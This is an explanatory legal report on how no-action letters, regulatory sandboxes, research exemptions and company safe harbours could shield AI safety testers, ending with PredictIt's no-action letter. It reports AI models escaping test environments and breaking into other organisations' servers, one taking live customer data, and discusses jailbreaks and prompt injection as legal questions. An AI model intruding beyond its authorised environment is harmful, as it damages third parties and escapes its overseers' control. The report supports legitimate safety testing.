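# Can discretionary exemptions safely host frontier AI safety research?

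## What is a discretionary exemption, and what forms does it take?

A discretionary exemption is permission to act outside a legal rule. An authority may grant, refuse or withdraw it by its own judgement. Lawyers often call it "relief". Financial regulators have issued relief for decades, usually to let a firm do something that the rules forbid or do not clearly allow. People who test AI systems for danger now need something similar, because some of their tests may break the law.

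An independent laboratory that wants to find out whether a new AI model can break into computers might build a practice network, connect the model to hacking tools and tell it to get in. The model should attack only machines that the laboratory owns, but it may reach others. In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic, a rival developer, soon disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert on these incidents, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, when the intruder is an autonomous AI agent.

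Before running the test, the laboratory writes to the authorities, describes the experiment and asks for an assurance that nobody will take action against it. The reply could take several legal forms, which differ a good deal in what the laboratory could do with them.

### What the tests involve

The laboratory is studying *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international internet policy forum, defines the term by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as models improve. The definition also covers agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human intervention. This matters legally because an agent with tools can carry out an intrusion that a plain chatbot could only describe.

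*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is narrower and tests whether a model can do something hazardous, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a weapon. The developer's safeguards can hide these capabilities in the ordinary product, so evaluators may ask for a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use the same version for a real cyberattack. Outside testing also takes up a developer's staff time and may expose its trade secrets. Evaluators often get only days with a model. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in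 2025, so an assurance that took the authorities two months to write would have come too late for them.

### No-action letters

In a no-action letter, an agency's staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against an activity the applicant has described. The practice developed at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, whose staff had to apply a vague statute. The Securities Act of 1933 requires registration before a public sale of stock, including by people who bought shares from the issuing company "with a view to" distributing them. Shareholders could not easily know how the SEC would later judge their intentions, so they wrote to the SEC to ask.

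*SEC No-Action Letters*, a 1972 study by Lockhart, describes how the staff decided requests for these letters. They ordinarily refused a shareholder who wanted to sell after only six months, because such a quick sale suggested that the shareholder had never meant to invest. A financial setback that the shareholder could not have foreseen might change the answer. In 1968, one SEC division was producing about 5,000 of these letters a year, though no statute or regulation required it to produce any. A laboratory unsure whether its test counts as access "without authorization" under the CFAA is in much the same position as those shareholders.

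Lockhart found that the SEC treated its staff's assurances as binding, although no court had settled whether it had to. In 1970, the SEC warned the public that staff responses were open to reconsideration. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act of 1933* that staff give the facts and their reasons in every non-routine letter and make the letter public.

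The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, drew sharper lines in a rule of December 1998. Before then, according to CFTC's *Applicability of New Definitions of "Exemptive," "No-Action" and "Interpretative" Letters* (1999), staff letters had gone by various names. The current text of the rule, 17 C.F.R. § 140.99, in eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, separates them by whom they bind and who may rely on them:

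- An exemptive letter releases the applicant from a specific provision. Staff can issue one only if the Commission itself has the power to exempt and has delegated that power to them. The letter binds the Commission and its staff, and only the named beneficiary may rely on it.
- A no-action letter conveys only that one division, or the general counsel's office, will not recommend enforcement. It does not bind the Commission or any other staff. Again, only the beneficiary may rely on it.
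- An interpretative letter gives written advice or guidance. It binds only the office that issued it, but people other than the beneficiary may rely on it.

The laboratory could not use this procedure itself, since the CFTC has no authority over hacking. If another agency copied it, the laboratory would have to name itself, describe a planned activity (not a past or hypothetical one), cite the legal authorities against its position, certify its facts and report any material change. Even then, the letter would be "entirely within the discretion" of the staff, and silence would not count as approval. The requirement to disclose material facts in advance also suits a stock sale better than an experiment in which nobody yet knows what the model will do.

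### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which admitted participants test a product or method for a fixed time under relaxed or specially guided rules. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for something unrelated, the sealed computing environment that holds a model during a test. OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox of that kind.) Regulatory sandboxes began in British finance. After a recommendation by the Government Office for Science, the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) whether such a scheme was feasible. FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) responded with a plan, and the FCA took its first applications in June 2016.

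A firm proposes a test and shows that it meets published criteria, including that the idea is new, is likely to benefit consumers and needs the sandbox. If the FCA accepts, it and the firm agree on the test's limits, safeguards and reporting. The firm then runs the test and submits a final report. Once the FCA has reviewed the report, the firm decides whether to offer the product more widely.

The relief varies from case to case. Under the 2015 plan, an unlicensed firm could get an authorisation restricted to the test. A licensed firm could get individual guidance or, if the FCA was reasonably satisfied that the test broke none of its requirements, a letter promising no enforcement. A test that clearly broke a rule needed a waiver, and the FCA could waive only rules within its power, which at the time excluded requirements from EU law. The FCA also thought it should keep the right to close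 a trial, and its promise not to enforce did not limit a firm's liability to customers.

The serious limit for the laboratory is that a sandbox regulator can waive only its own rules, and hacking is a crime under a statute that prosecutors enforce. Places are also scarce. The FCA supported 50 firms from 146 applications in the first two rounds, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Legislators have since applied the idea to AI. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes, and the SANDBOX Act, a US bill from September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations, according to the law firm Steptoe.

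### Research exemptions

A research exemption permits research that a law would otherwise prohibit. A legislature can write the exemption into the law, or the law can let an official grant it. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 provides for both kinds. It forbids circumventing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The statute itself exempts security testing, and every three years the Librarian of Congress may add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, even when AI generates it, and the United Kingdom's testing defence for CSAM is another research exemption.

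A researcher who meets the conditions of a statutory exemption is covered without having to apply. Such an exemption is barely discretionary, because once a legislature has enacted it, no official can take it away from a single laboratory at will. But it is the obvious alternative if letters and sandboxes prove too fragile.

### Enforcement policies and company permission

Prosecutors can also publish a policy on which cases they will decline to prosecute. Under the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual, last revised in May 2022, US prosecutors should decline a hacking case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to make such systems safer. The department took this definition from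 the 2021 round of copyright exemptions. It states that the policy creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

The laboratory might not fit the definition anyway, because studying what a model can do to computers may not count as looking for a flaw in one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside security testers, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

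The owner of a system can consent to a test of it. HackerOne (2026) wrote standard terms for a safe harbour, a stated set of conditions under which nobody will sue, prosecute or bar the tester. Companies that adopt the terms agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The terms apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a developer's model gets into someone else's servers, the developer cannot excuse the intrusion. Consent can also come through a negotiated agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside developers' offices, and it lists legal protections among the terms that both sides should settle in advance.

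The table compares the forms, using the CFTC's rule as the model for letters and the FCA's 2015 plan as the model for sandboxes. It describes the SANDBOX Act as introduced.

| Form | Who grants it | Does a statute back it? | Who may rely on it | Are reasons owed? | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Agency staff | No statute requires it; agency rules set the procedure | The named applicant | Not under the CFTC rule; courts disagree about withdrawal | No standard term | Staff withdraw it |
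| Regulatory sandbox | The regulator | Yes, through its existing powers | The admitted firm | Entry criteria are public; the plan has no duty to explain a closure | The agreed test period | The test finishes or the regulator closes it |
| SANDBOX Act waiver (proposed) | The agency concerned, or the White House science office on appeal | Yes, if Congress passes it | The approved applicant | Courts could review refusals and withdrawals | Two years, renewable up to ten | Expiry, or withdrawal for breach of its terms |
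| Research exemption | A legislature, or an official acting under a statute | Yes | Anyone who meets the conditions | From an official, generally yes; from a legislature, no | Indefinitely in a statute; three years for the temporary copyright exemptions | Repeal, amendment or non-renewal |
| Enforcement policy | A prosecuting authority | No | Nobody, as an enforceable right | No | No set term | The authority rewrites it |
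| Company permission | The system's owner | No; it rests on consent or contract | Testers who keep to the terms | Only if the contract provides for them | While the terms stand | The company changes its terms or the engagement ends |

The laboratory would want a quick answer that addresses its own facts and binds everyone who could bring a case, but none of these gives it all three.

### Why agencies use them, and what "safely" means

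To change a regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final choice, but a staff letter needs only an application and a signature. In Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt’s legal struggle could hamper regulators*, the regulatory lawyer Connor Raso calls such letters the "grease" of administrative programmes and compares them to a handshake rather than a binding contract.

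Agencies can also fit the conditions to the case. For a trial of blockchain payments, the FCA suggested admitting only sophisticated customers who had given informed consent, and checking every day that transactions went through correctly. The FCA would also learn how a product behaved with real customers before it reached a mass market, and an agency that supervised hacking tests could similarly learn how they go wrong.

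The same informality makes relief easy to undo. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set up a narrow no-action programme. In 2019, under a new administration, it widened the programme and said it expected to end no-action letters only rarely. Under the next administration, the Bureau abolished the programme, Brookings notes. In 2022, CFTC staff withdrew the no-action letter under which PredictIt, a political prediction market, had operated for eight years.

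Whether a discretionary exemption can *safely* host frontier AI research therefore depends partly on how well it protects the researcher. A laboratory is legally secure if it can rely on the assurance during and after the work, against anyone who might prosecute or sue.

"Safely" also has to cover the public, who need protection from the testing itself. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, describes a model that mistook a real company for the fictional target of a security exercise, broke in and took several hundred rows of live customer data. Neither the company nor the laboratory noticed for three months. A no-action letter would not have protected those customers. A power to stop the test immediately might have helped them if anyone had been monitoring it, but the same power would expose a laboratory that has just hired staff for a two-year programme to a sudden halt.

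## Which laws can AI safety testing break, and what protection do testers have now?

A tester who persuades a chatbot to produce something its developer forbids has probably broken only a contract. The legal risk grows if the test reaches someone else's computer, bypasses a digital lock, or produces material that is illegal to hold or share. In the United States, different authorities enforce the separate laws covering these situations, so a laboratory seeking an assurance would have to ask several of them. Private parties, such as a company whose servers the model entered, could also sue the laboratory.

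### Computer intrusion

The broadest offence in the CFAA, the 1986 anti-hacking statute, is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation one has. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and reading a file can count as obtaining information.

Most of the argument is about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who types a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards) into their own chatbot account is using a service they are entitled to use. The customer has a weaker defence if the prompt brings up another user's files, which they were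 never entitled to access. The Court did not decide whether a written policy alone, without a technical barrier, can make part of a system off limits.

A written demand to stop can make further access unauthorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving such a demand. Breaking the terms of use would not have been enough on its own. The ruling creates a legal risk for a tester who opens a new account after the developer has closed the old one, particularly if the developer explained the closure in writing.

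Intent is difficult to prove when an AI agent carries out an attack. If a laboratory tells a model to attack a practice network and the model attacks a stranger's server, as happened in 2026, a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended the access or the damage. That is hard after one accident, but easier if the laboratory saw the model escape and then ran the same set-up again. The server's owner can also sue under the CFAA, usually if losses reach $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the break-in. The owner would also have to prove intent, but could add a negligence claim, which does not require it.

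### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans breaking digital locks, which it calls technological measures, even if the person who breaks the lock copies nothing. To count, a measure must ordinarily require a key, a process or some similar step, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anybody can reach the work. Encryption on a program's code easily qualifies. A safety filter fits the definition much less clearly, because the person whose prompt it blocks is already using the program, and the reply it holds back may not be a copyrighted work.

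A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. These damages could add up quickly in automated red teaming, where a program may send a model thousands of hostile prompts. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain.

The exemptions for security work give AI safety testers limited protection. The permanent one, which Congress wrote into the statute, requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The Librarian of Congress's temporary exemption for good-faith security research is wider because it also covers a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired. A laboratory can use it to take apart software on its own machine, but needs the developer's permission to do so on the developer's servers, where the strongest models run. Both exemptions are also for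 research on security flaws, which does not include testing whether an image model draws every surgeon as a man.

### Hazardous information and illegal images

US export controls can restrict what testers tell foreign nationals, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department regulates goods with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department regulates arms. Both also restrict listed technical information and treat sharing it with a foreign national as an export. Sharing it without a required licence breaks the rules. The controls do not cover published material or ordinary fundamental research.

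In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model that repeats a chemistry textbook creates no legal problem, because the textbook is public. Legal exposure begins if the model works out something that is in no textbook, which is also the result that would most worry the evaluators. They cannot know beforehand which kind of answer they will get, and a foreign colleague may have read the transcript before a specialist decides whether the answer is on a control list.

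Congress has also made it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the instructions to serve a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. An evaluator who reports a model's answer to its developer has no such intention. The rules on nuclear weapons are stricter. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about weapon design, whatever its source, unless the government has declassified it. This would seem to include a new design generated by a language model. Passing on restricted information is a crime if the person has reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article on the hydrogen bomb based on unclassified material. The government later dropped the case.

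The law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the strictest, because knowing possession is a crime whatever the reason. Federal law covers computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from photographs of a real child. Someone who tests whether an image model will make such images has probably committed the offence if it does.

### Terms of service

The legal risk that testers face most often is breach of contract. An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not ask its models to do, and its terms of service make that list binding. A single forbidden prompt is a breach, even if the tester causes no harm and hacks nothing. The company can then close the account or sue. Closing the account is much cheaper, and in a lawsuit the company would struggle to prove what a single jailbreak had cost it.

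*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of how this works in practice, though it is now more than two years old. It found that the leading companies' terms at the time prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive model flaws. The wording served to deter misuse, but it did not distinguish people who wanted to misuse the models from people who wanted to report a fault.

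Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues cite an article on this by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, an artist who is also one of their co-authors. Southen had been showing that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. A suspension can also disrupt a researcher's other projects, because the same account may support work unrelated to safety.

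Some companies ran programmes that gave selected researchers permission to test their models. Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute. Applicants had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and outsiders might get no reply. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a backlog of applications and too few staff to read them may have been part of the problem.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

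University computer-security researchers had faced legal threats and lawsuits for two decades before the Department of Justice adopted its charging policy in May 2022. The policy spares good-faith security research from prosecution. It also bars prosecutors from treating a breach of a website's terms alone as unauthorised access, which protects ordinary jailbreaking. But once someone has received and understood a clear written order to stop, the department regards further access as unauthorised, much as the court did in *Power Ventures*.

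The policy gives little protection to tests of hacking agents. A test on the laboratory's own practice network does not need it, because the laboratory has authorised the access. The policy would matter only if the model escaped that network and entered someone else's server. The laboratory would then have to argue that the model did so solely to test or correct a security flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. An accident meets neither condition. A prosecutor might well decline the case because the access was unintentional, but that defence comes from the statute and would exist without the policy.

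The policy also has no effect on state prosecutors, who enforce their states' own hacking laws, or on private plaintiffs. It does not cover export controls or CSAM.

In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted US companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, each operation needs approval from two officials, one chosen by the attorney general and the other by the secretary of homeland security. Companies must also put up at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break the rules. The memorandum requires them to comply with the CFAA but does not amend it. The law firm Crowell & Moring read it as an attempt to give immunity from federal prosecution, with no apparent protection from civil suits. The memorandum contains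 nothing for good-faith researchers, whose position under the CFAA still depends on the 2022 policy. Disclose.io has an interest in stressing the contrast between these companies and researchers, but its point about the statute is right.

### The 2024 copyright decision

AI researchers came closest to a formal exemption in the Copyright Office's ninth triennial rulemaking, which began in June 2023. People who want a new exemption file a petition. The Office then groups the petitions into classes, takes written comments and holds hearings.

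The petition on AI became Class 4. Its supporters wanted an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, including work on biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. This would have covered research on the harms that the existing exemption for security research leaves out.

The witnesses at the April 2024 hearing included Longpre, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies on security research (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Representatives of the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs were also on the panel. Their presence reflected the original purpose of section 1201, which Congress wrote in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind. The AI researchers were trying to fit a quite different problem into it.

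The fit gave them trouble. In a letter that August, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) listed the barriers that they regarded as technological protection measures:

- loss of access to an account
- filters that block a user's prompts
- classifiers or guardrails that block a model's replies
- limits on how often an account may use the model
- other limits on access to the model or its outputs

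They insisted that researchers met these barriers in practice. That was surely true, but it did not settle whether getting round them was legally circumvention. An exemption would not have removed the barriers either, and companies could still have closed researchers' accounts.

The Register has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA (2024) supported an exemption, modelled largely on the one for security research, but doubted that section 1201 covered several of the listed barriers or the ways around them. It asked the Register to recommend the exemption if the section did cover them, because the researchers had otherwise made their case. If the section did not, NTIA wanted her to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty was itself a burden on research of public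 importance. As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some AI research.

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended more than two dozen other exemptions, so there was no general hostility to exemptions that year.

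Perlmutter reasoned that the harms the researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI mattered, but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it.

The legal standard made that reasoning hard to avoid. Under the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the evidence must show that the ban on circumvention will more likely than not harm people's ability to make lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. Harm from any other source does not count, however serious. If a jailbreak prompt is not circumvention, the ban does not forbid it and there is nothing to exempt.

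The refusal therefore included the clarification that NTIA and the Hacking Policy Council had requested. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists techniques that, in the Office's view, do not by themselves violate section 1201, including jailbreak prompts, prompt injection (feeding a model text that overrides its instructions) and opening a new account after losing an old one. The Center called the reasoning good news but warned that testers still faced some legal risk under section 1201 and the CFAA.

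An exemption would have been more secure in one respect, because it is a regulation that courts would have to apply while it lasted. The Office's reading of the statute is an opinion, which a judge may find persuasive or reject. But an exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it, while the opinion has no expiry date and applies to everyone without conditions.

Companies still try to use section 1201 against people who get around a website's controls. Google sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results and sells access to them. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again, as Masnick and Dark Helmet reported on the technology blog Techdirt. Reddit has brought a similar claim against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. Neither case is about safety research. The dismissal is mildly encouraging for testers, but the suits show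 that a large company may be willing to make this argument in court.

The clearance under section 1201 doesn't cover the other laws, so a technique can be fairly safe under one law and risky under another. The table shows how the statutes and rulings above appear to apply to some common situations.

| What happens in the test | Developer's terms | Section 1201 | CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester sends jailbreak prompts from their own account | Usually a breach | No violation by itself | Unlikely, unless the prompts expose data that was closed to the tester |
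| The tester opens a new account after a suspension | Usually a breach | No violation by itself | Possible, especially after a written order to stop |
| The tester breaks the encryption on software on their own machine | Depends on the licence | A violation unless an exemption applies | Unlikely, since the tester controls the machine |
| The tester enters the developer's servers without permission | A breach | Likely, if a lock protects the files | A violation |
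| The tester's AI agent enters a stranger's server | May be a breach | Depends on whether the agent breaks a lock | Depends on whether a person intended the access |

### The rulemaking now under way

The tenth rulemaking is the researchers' first chance to make their case again. Petitions were due in August 2026, and on October 28 the Copyright Office proposed ten classes for new or wider exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* names only one of the classes, on repair, so it does not show whether AI research is among them. The first round of comments closes on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments are due by February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. Any new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

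The exemption for good-faith security research looks safer. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption met serious opposition, so its users must go through the full process again and defend it with fresh evidence. Anyone who relies on a temporary exemption could face the same requirement.

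The Office's clarification would make a new AI exemption harder to obtain. In 2024, petitioners could say that nobody knew whether a jailbreak was circumvention. Now that the Office has answered that question, they would need examples of research that does involve circumvention, such as getting past encryption to inspect a model's files.

Testers would also face a limit that NTIA identified for every exemption of this kind. Section 1201 separately bans supplying tools or services for circumvention, and the exemptions granted every three years do not lift that ban. NTIA thought that most people would need someone else's help to use an exemption, so the ban risked making exemptions worthless in practice. An academic group with no specialist in breaking software protection would need such help. NTIA also complained that a three-year cycle responds poorly to fast-moving technology. Several generations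 of AI models come out in that time.

NTIA also urged the Office to ignore harm to a company's reputation when it weighs an exemption, because people often need exemptions to criticise a product. This recommendation bears directly on safety testing, since a developer whose model fails a published safety test could claim substantial harm to its reputation.

### Company safe harbours

If platforms are the main obstacle, as Perlmutter concluded, they are also the obvious place to look for a remedy. Longpre and colleagues had already proposed one in March 2024, asking AI companies to commit voluntarily to what they called a legal and a technical safe harbour.

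Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting faults. The proposal extended the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to cover any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy normally forbids. It would therefore have included tests for bias and harmful content, which the department's wording may leave out.

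The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher locked out by an automated system. However, a person planning a fraud can also claim to be a researcher, and the company has to tell the two apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, which would also stop a company from favouring its friends. Failing that, a company should at least give a suspended researcher an explanation and a way to appeal.

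HackerOne's standard terms of January 2026 address much of the legal side of protecting testers. They give testers a limited exemption from a company's terms of service, which removes the contractual reason for suspending an account, but an automated filter could still close the account before anyone checked. Each company also chooses whether to adopt the terms.

### Access programmes in 2026

Developers have meanwhile moved towards vetting the people who use their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a lower tier for defensive work, Daybreak Blue, and a stricter one for offensive security research, Daybreak Red. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier alone. *Policy Pulse* reported that the model completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 2% for what Blue users could access and 1.5% for the standard model. The lower tier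 is therefore hardly more useful than an ordinary account for measuring dangerous capabilities.

Users must prove their identity and sign a legal attestation to enter the Red tier. Since September, individual Daybreak users have also needed a hardware security key. Google's comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program, supplies a hacking version of its Gemini model to "trusted defenders".

As of early September, neither company had published its admission criteria, according to a later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), so it is hard to say who can be removed from the programmes and on what grounds. A false attestation or a missing security key would presumably justify removal. In other cases, a researcher whom a company turns away or expels has no public standard to judge the decision by. Longpre and colleagues made the same complaint about researcher programmes in 2024. It matters more now because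 the restricted models are the ones whose capabilities most need outside examination.

A developer can also halt outside testing for all testers at once. After break-ins by its own models in 2026, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, along with some of its own internal testing. It now requires outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened test environment that has no internet access by default. These precautions were reasonable, but the pause stopped outside testers even though they had done nothing that called for punishment.

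The government can narrow access as well. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers after two White House offices asked it to restrict deployment. The next day the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Independent security researchers were not in the approved group, according to the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). These researchers could have had every legal assurance and still been unable to test the model.

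### Does legal fear really deter testers?

There is good evidence that companies obstruct independent testing, but much weaker evidence that fear of the law stops it. The two causes are easy to confuse because a researcher may give up after losing an account or for fear of a lawsuit.

Longpre and colleagues describe several ways in which researchers are deterred. Some wait for somebody else to try a method, then copy whatever went unpunished. Some share their findings only with close contacts. Others choose safer subjects, studying a model's text instead of its images or tool use, where the risks would be more alarming. All of these effects are plausible, and the last would be especially damaging because it would steer researchers away from the worst risks.

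But these observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors did not run a survey or count the projects that people dropped or delayed, and they were also campaigning for a remedy. Their paper lists many published studies in which outsiders broke the safeguards of released models, for example by translating prompts into less common languages or by retraining a model through the developer's own service. This suggests that any deterrent effect was partial, though it does not refute the authors, because a list of published work cannot include studies that nobody dared to begin.

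History lends them some support. In 2001 a music-industry group warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he might be liable under the DMCA if he presented a paper on weaknesses in its music-protection technology. He withdrew the paper from a conference and presented it elsewhere months later, after going to court. *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reports that Casey Ellis, the founder of the security-testing company Bugcrowd, said the use of the DMCA against researchers had had a chilling effect. He was referring to this longer record. Bugcrowd, like HackerOne, makes its money from outside testing and would benefit from clearer protection.

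The Register and the researchers were partly answering different questions. She had to decide whether section 1201 was causing the harm, and on the evidence before her she was probably right that it was not. The researchers were describing the combined effect of contracts, account closures and several statutes of uncertain scope on people who mostly had no lawyer. NTIA came closer to the researchers' view by treating legal uncertainty as a burden in itself. The Copyright Office's statement that jailbreaks are not circumvention should have reduced that burden, at least for researchers who know about it.

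For discretionary exemptions, the strong evidence about accounts matters more than the weak legal evidence. A letter from a prosecutor or regulator would not reopen a closed account or get anyone into Daybreak Red. For people who test chatbots by writing prompts, a binding promise from the developer would probably be worth more than any government assurance.

That judgement rests on evidence from 2024, when most outside testing consisted of prompting models. A laboratory that runs hacking agents has much more reason to worry about the CFAA. The developer's promise also protects it less, because an escaped agent's victim is likely to be another company that made no such promise.

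## What happened to a research project that relied on a no-action letter?

Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, launched the political prediction market PredictIt in 2014 to produce data for research. From the start, the market relied on a no-action letter from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC withdrew the letter in 2022, and PredictIt survived, but only after almost three years in court.

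### The 2014 letter

PredictIt's users trade contracts on questions such as who will win a presidential nomination. A contract pays $1 if the prediction comes true and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 56 cents suggests that traders see about a 56% chance. Researchers can compare these prices with polls or study how traders react to news. A market that offers such contracts in the United States normally has to register with the CFTC.

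The university's request for an exemption had a precedent. The University of Iowa had run the Iowa Electronic Markets for research and teaching since before 1993, also under CFTC no-action letters. Unpaid faculty members operated the markets, traders could stake at most $500 on a contract, and each election market admitted at most 2,000 traders.

In August 2014 Victoria University of Wellington (2014) asked to copy the Iowa model on a larger scale. It argued that when few people trade, a single trader can move the price, which makes the data less accurate. It proposed a limit of 5,000 traders and a maximum stake of $850, roughly equivalent to $500 in 1992. It also wanted to open the political markets to the general public and to advertise a little.

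The CFTC's Division of Market Oversight agreed on October 29, about two months later. The staff relied on the university's own description of a small, non-profit research market that three professors and an administrator would oversee without pay (CFTC 2014). Aristotle International, a company that sells data and technology to political campaigns, would check traders' ages and identities. The staff warned in the letter that any change in the facts might void the relief, and they kept the power to modify or end it at their discretion.

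### Eight years of informal supervision

PredictIt opened within weeks, and a disagreement over what its contracts could cover began almost at once. The university's request had mentioned further contracts on "significant Political Events". The staff wrote that the political market would "include" contracts on presidential elections, vice-presidential nominees and control of Congress, but did not specify what else it could include. Of the first 33 contracts, 14 had nothing to do with an election, including one on whether Iran would agree to a nuclear deal.

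In late November the division's chief counsel emailed Aristotle's lawyer to object to a contract on the number of Ebola cases in the United States. He described the letter's examples as non-exclusive, but saw no connection between Ebola and elections "or any other meaningful political question". PredictIt dropped the contract and took his silence about the others as approval.

The university's lawyers maintain that this email was the only written guidance PredictIt received on how staff interpreted the letter (Nightingale and Barker, 2023, *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03*). Later guidance came in meetings and calls, and it became stricter. In 2020 the division's director wanted every contract to relate closely to the outcome of a particular election. In June 2022 Vincent McGonagle, who had signed the original letter and was director again, suggested that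 only US elections might qualify.

Aristotle's role also changed as the site grew. Interest surged during the 2016 presidential campaign, and the university asked Aristotle for more day-to-day help. The number of funded accounts rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to 43,000 in 2019, and the company invested more in the platform to keep up. By 2021 Aristotle was providing the website and trading software, writing questions, settling contracts and handling complaints.

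The staff knew a good deal about this. In 2017 they sent Aristotle twelve questions about its services, revenue and profit, which the company answered at a meeting. The university and Aristotle also requested formal changes to the letter in 2017 and 2019, partly because inactive traders were using up places under the 5,000 limit. Neither request succeeded, so the market kept growing under terms that described a much simpler project.

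### The withdrawal

*CFTC Letter No. 22-08* (McGonagle, 2022) withdrew the relief on August 4, 2022. The letter listed nine conditions and stated that the university "has not operated its market in compliance with the terms", but it did not identify which conditions the university had broken. PredictIt could list no new contracts, and even existing contracts that complied had to close by February 15, 2023. Anyone who had bet on the 2024 presidential election would have to get out 21 months before the vote.

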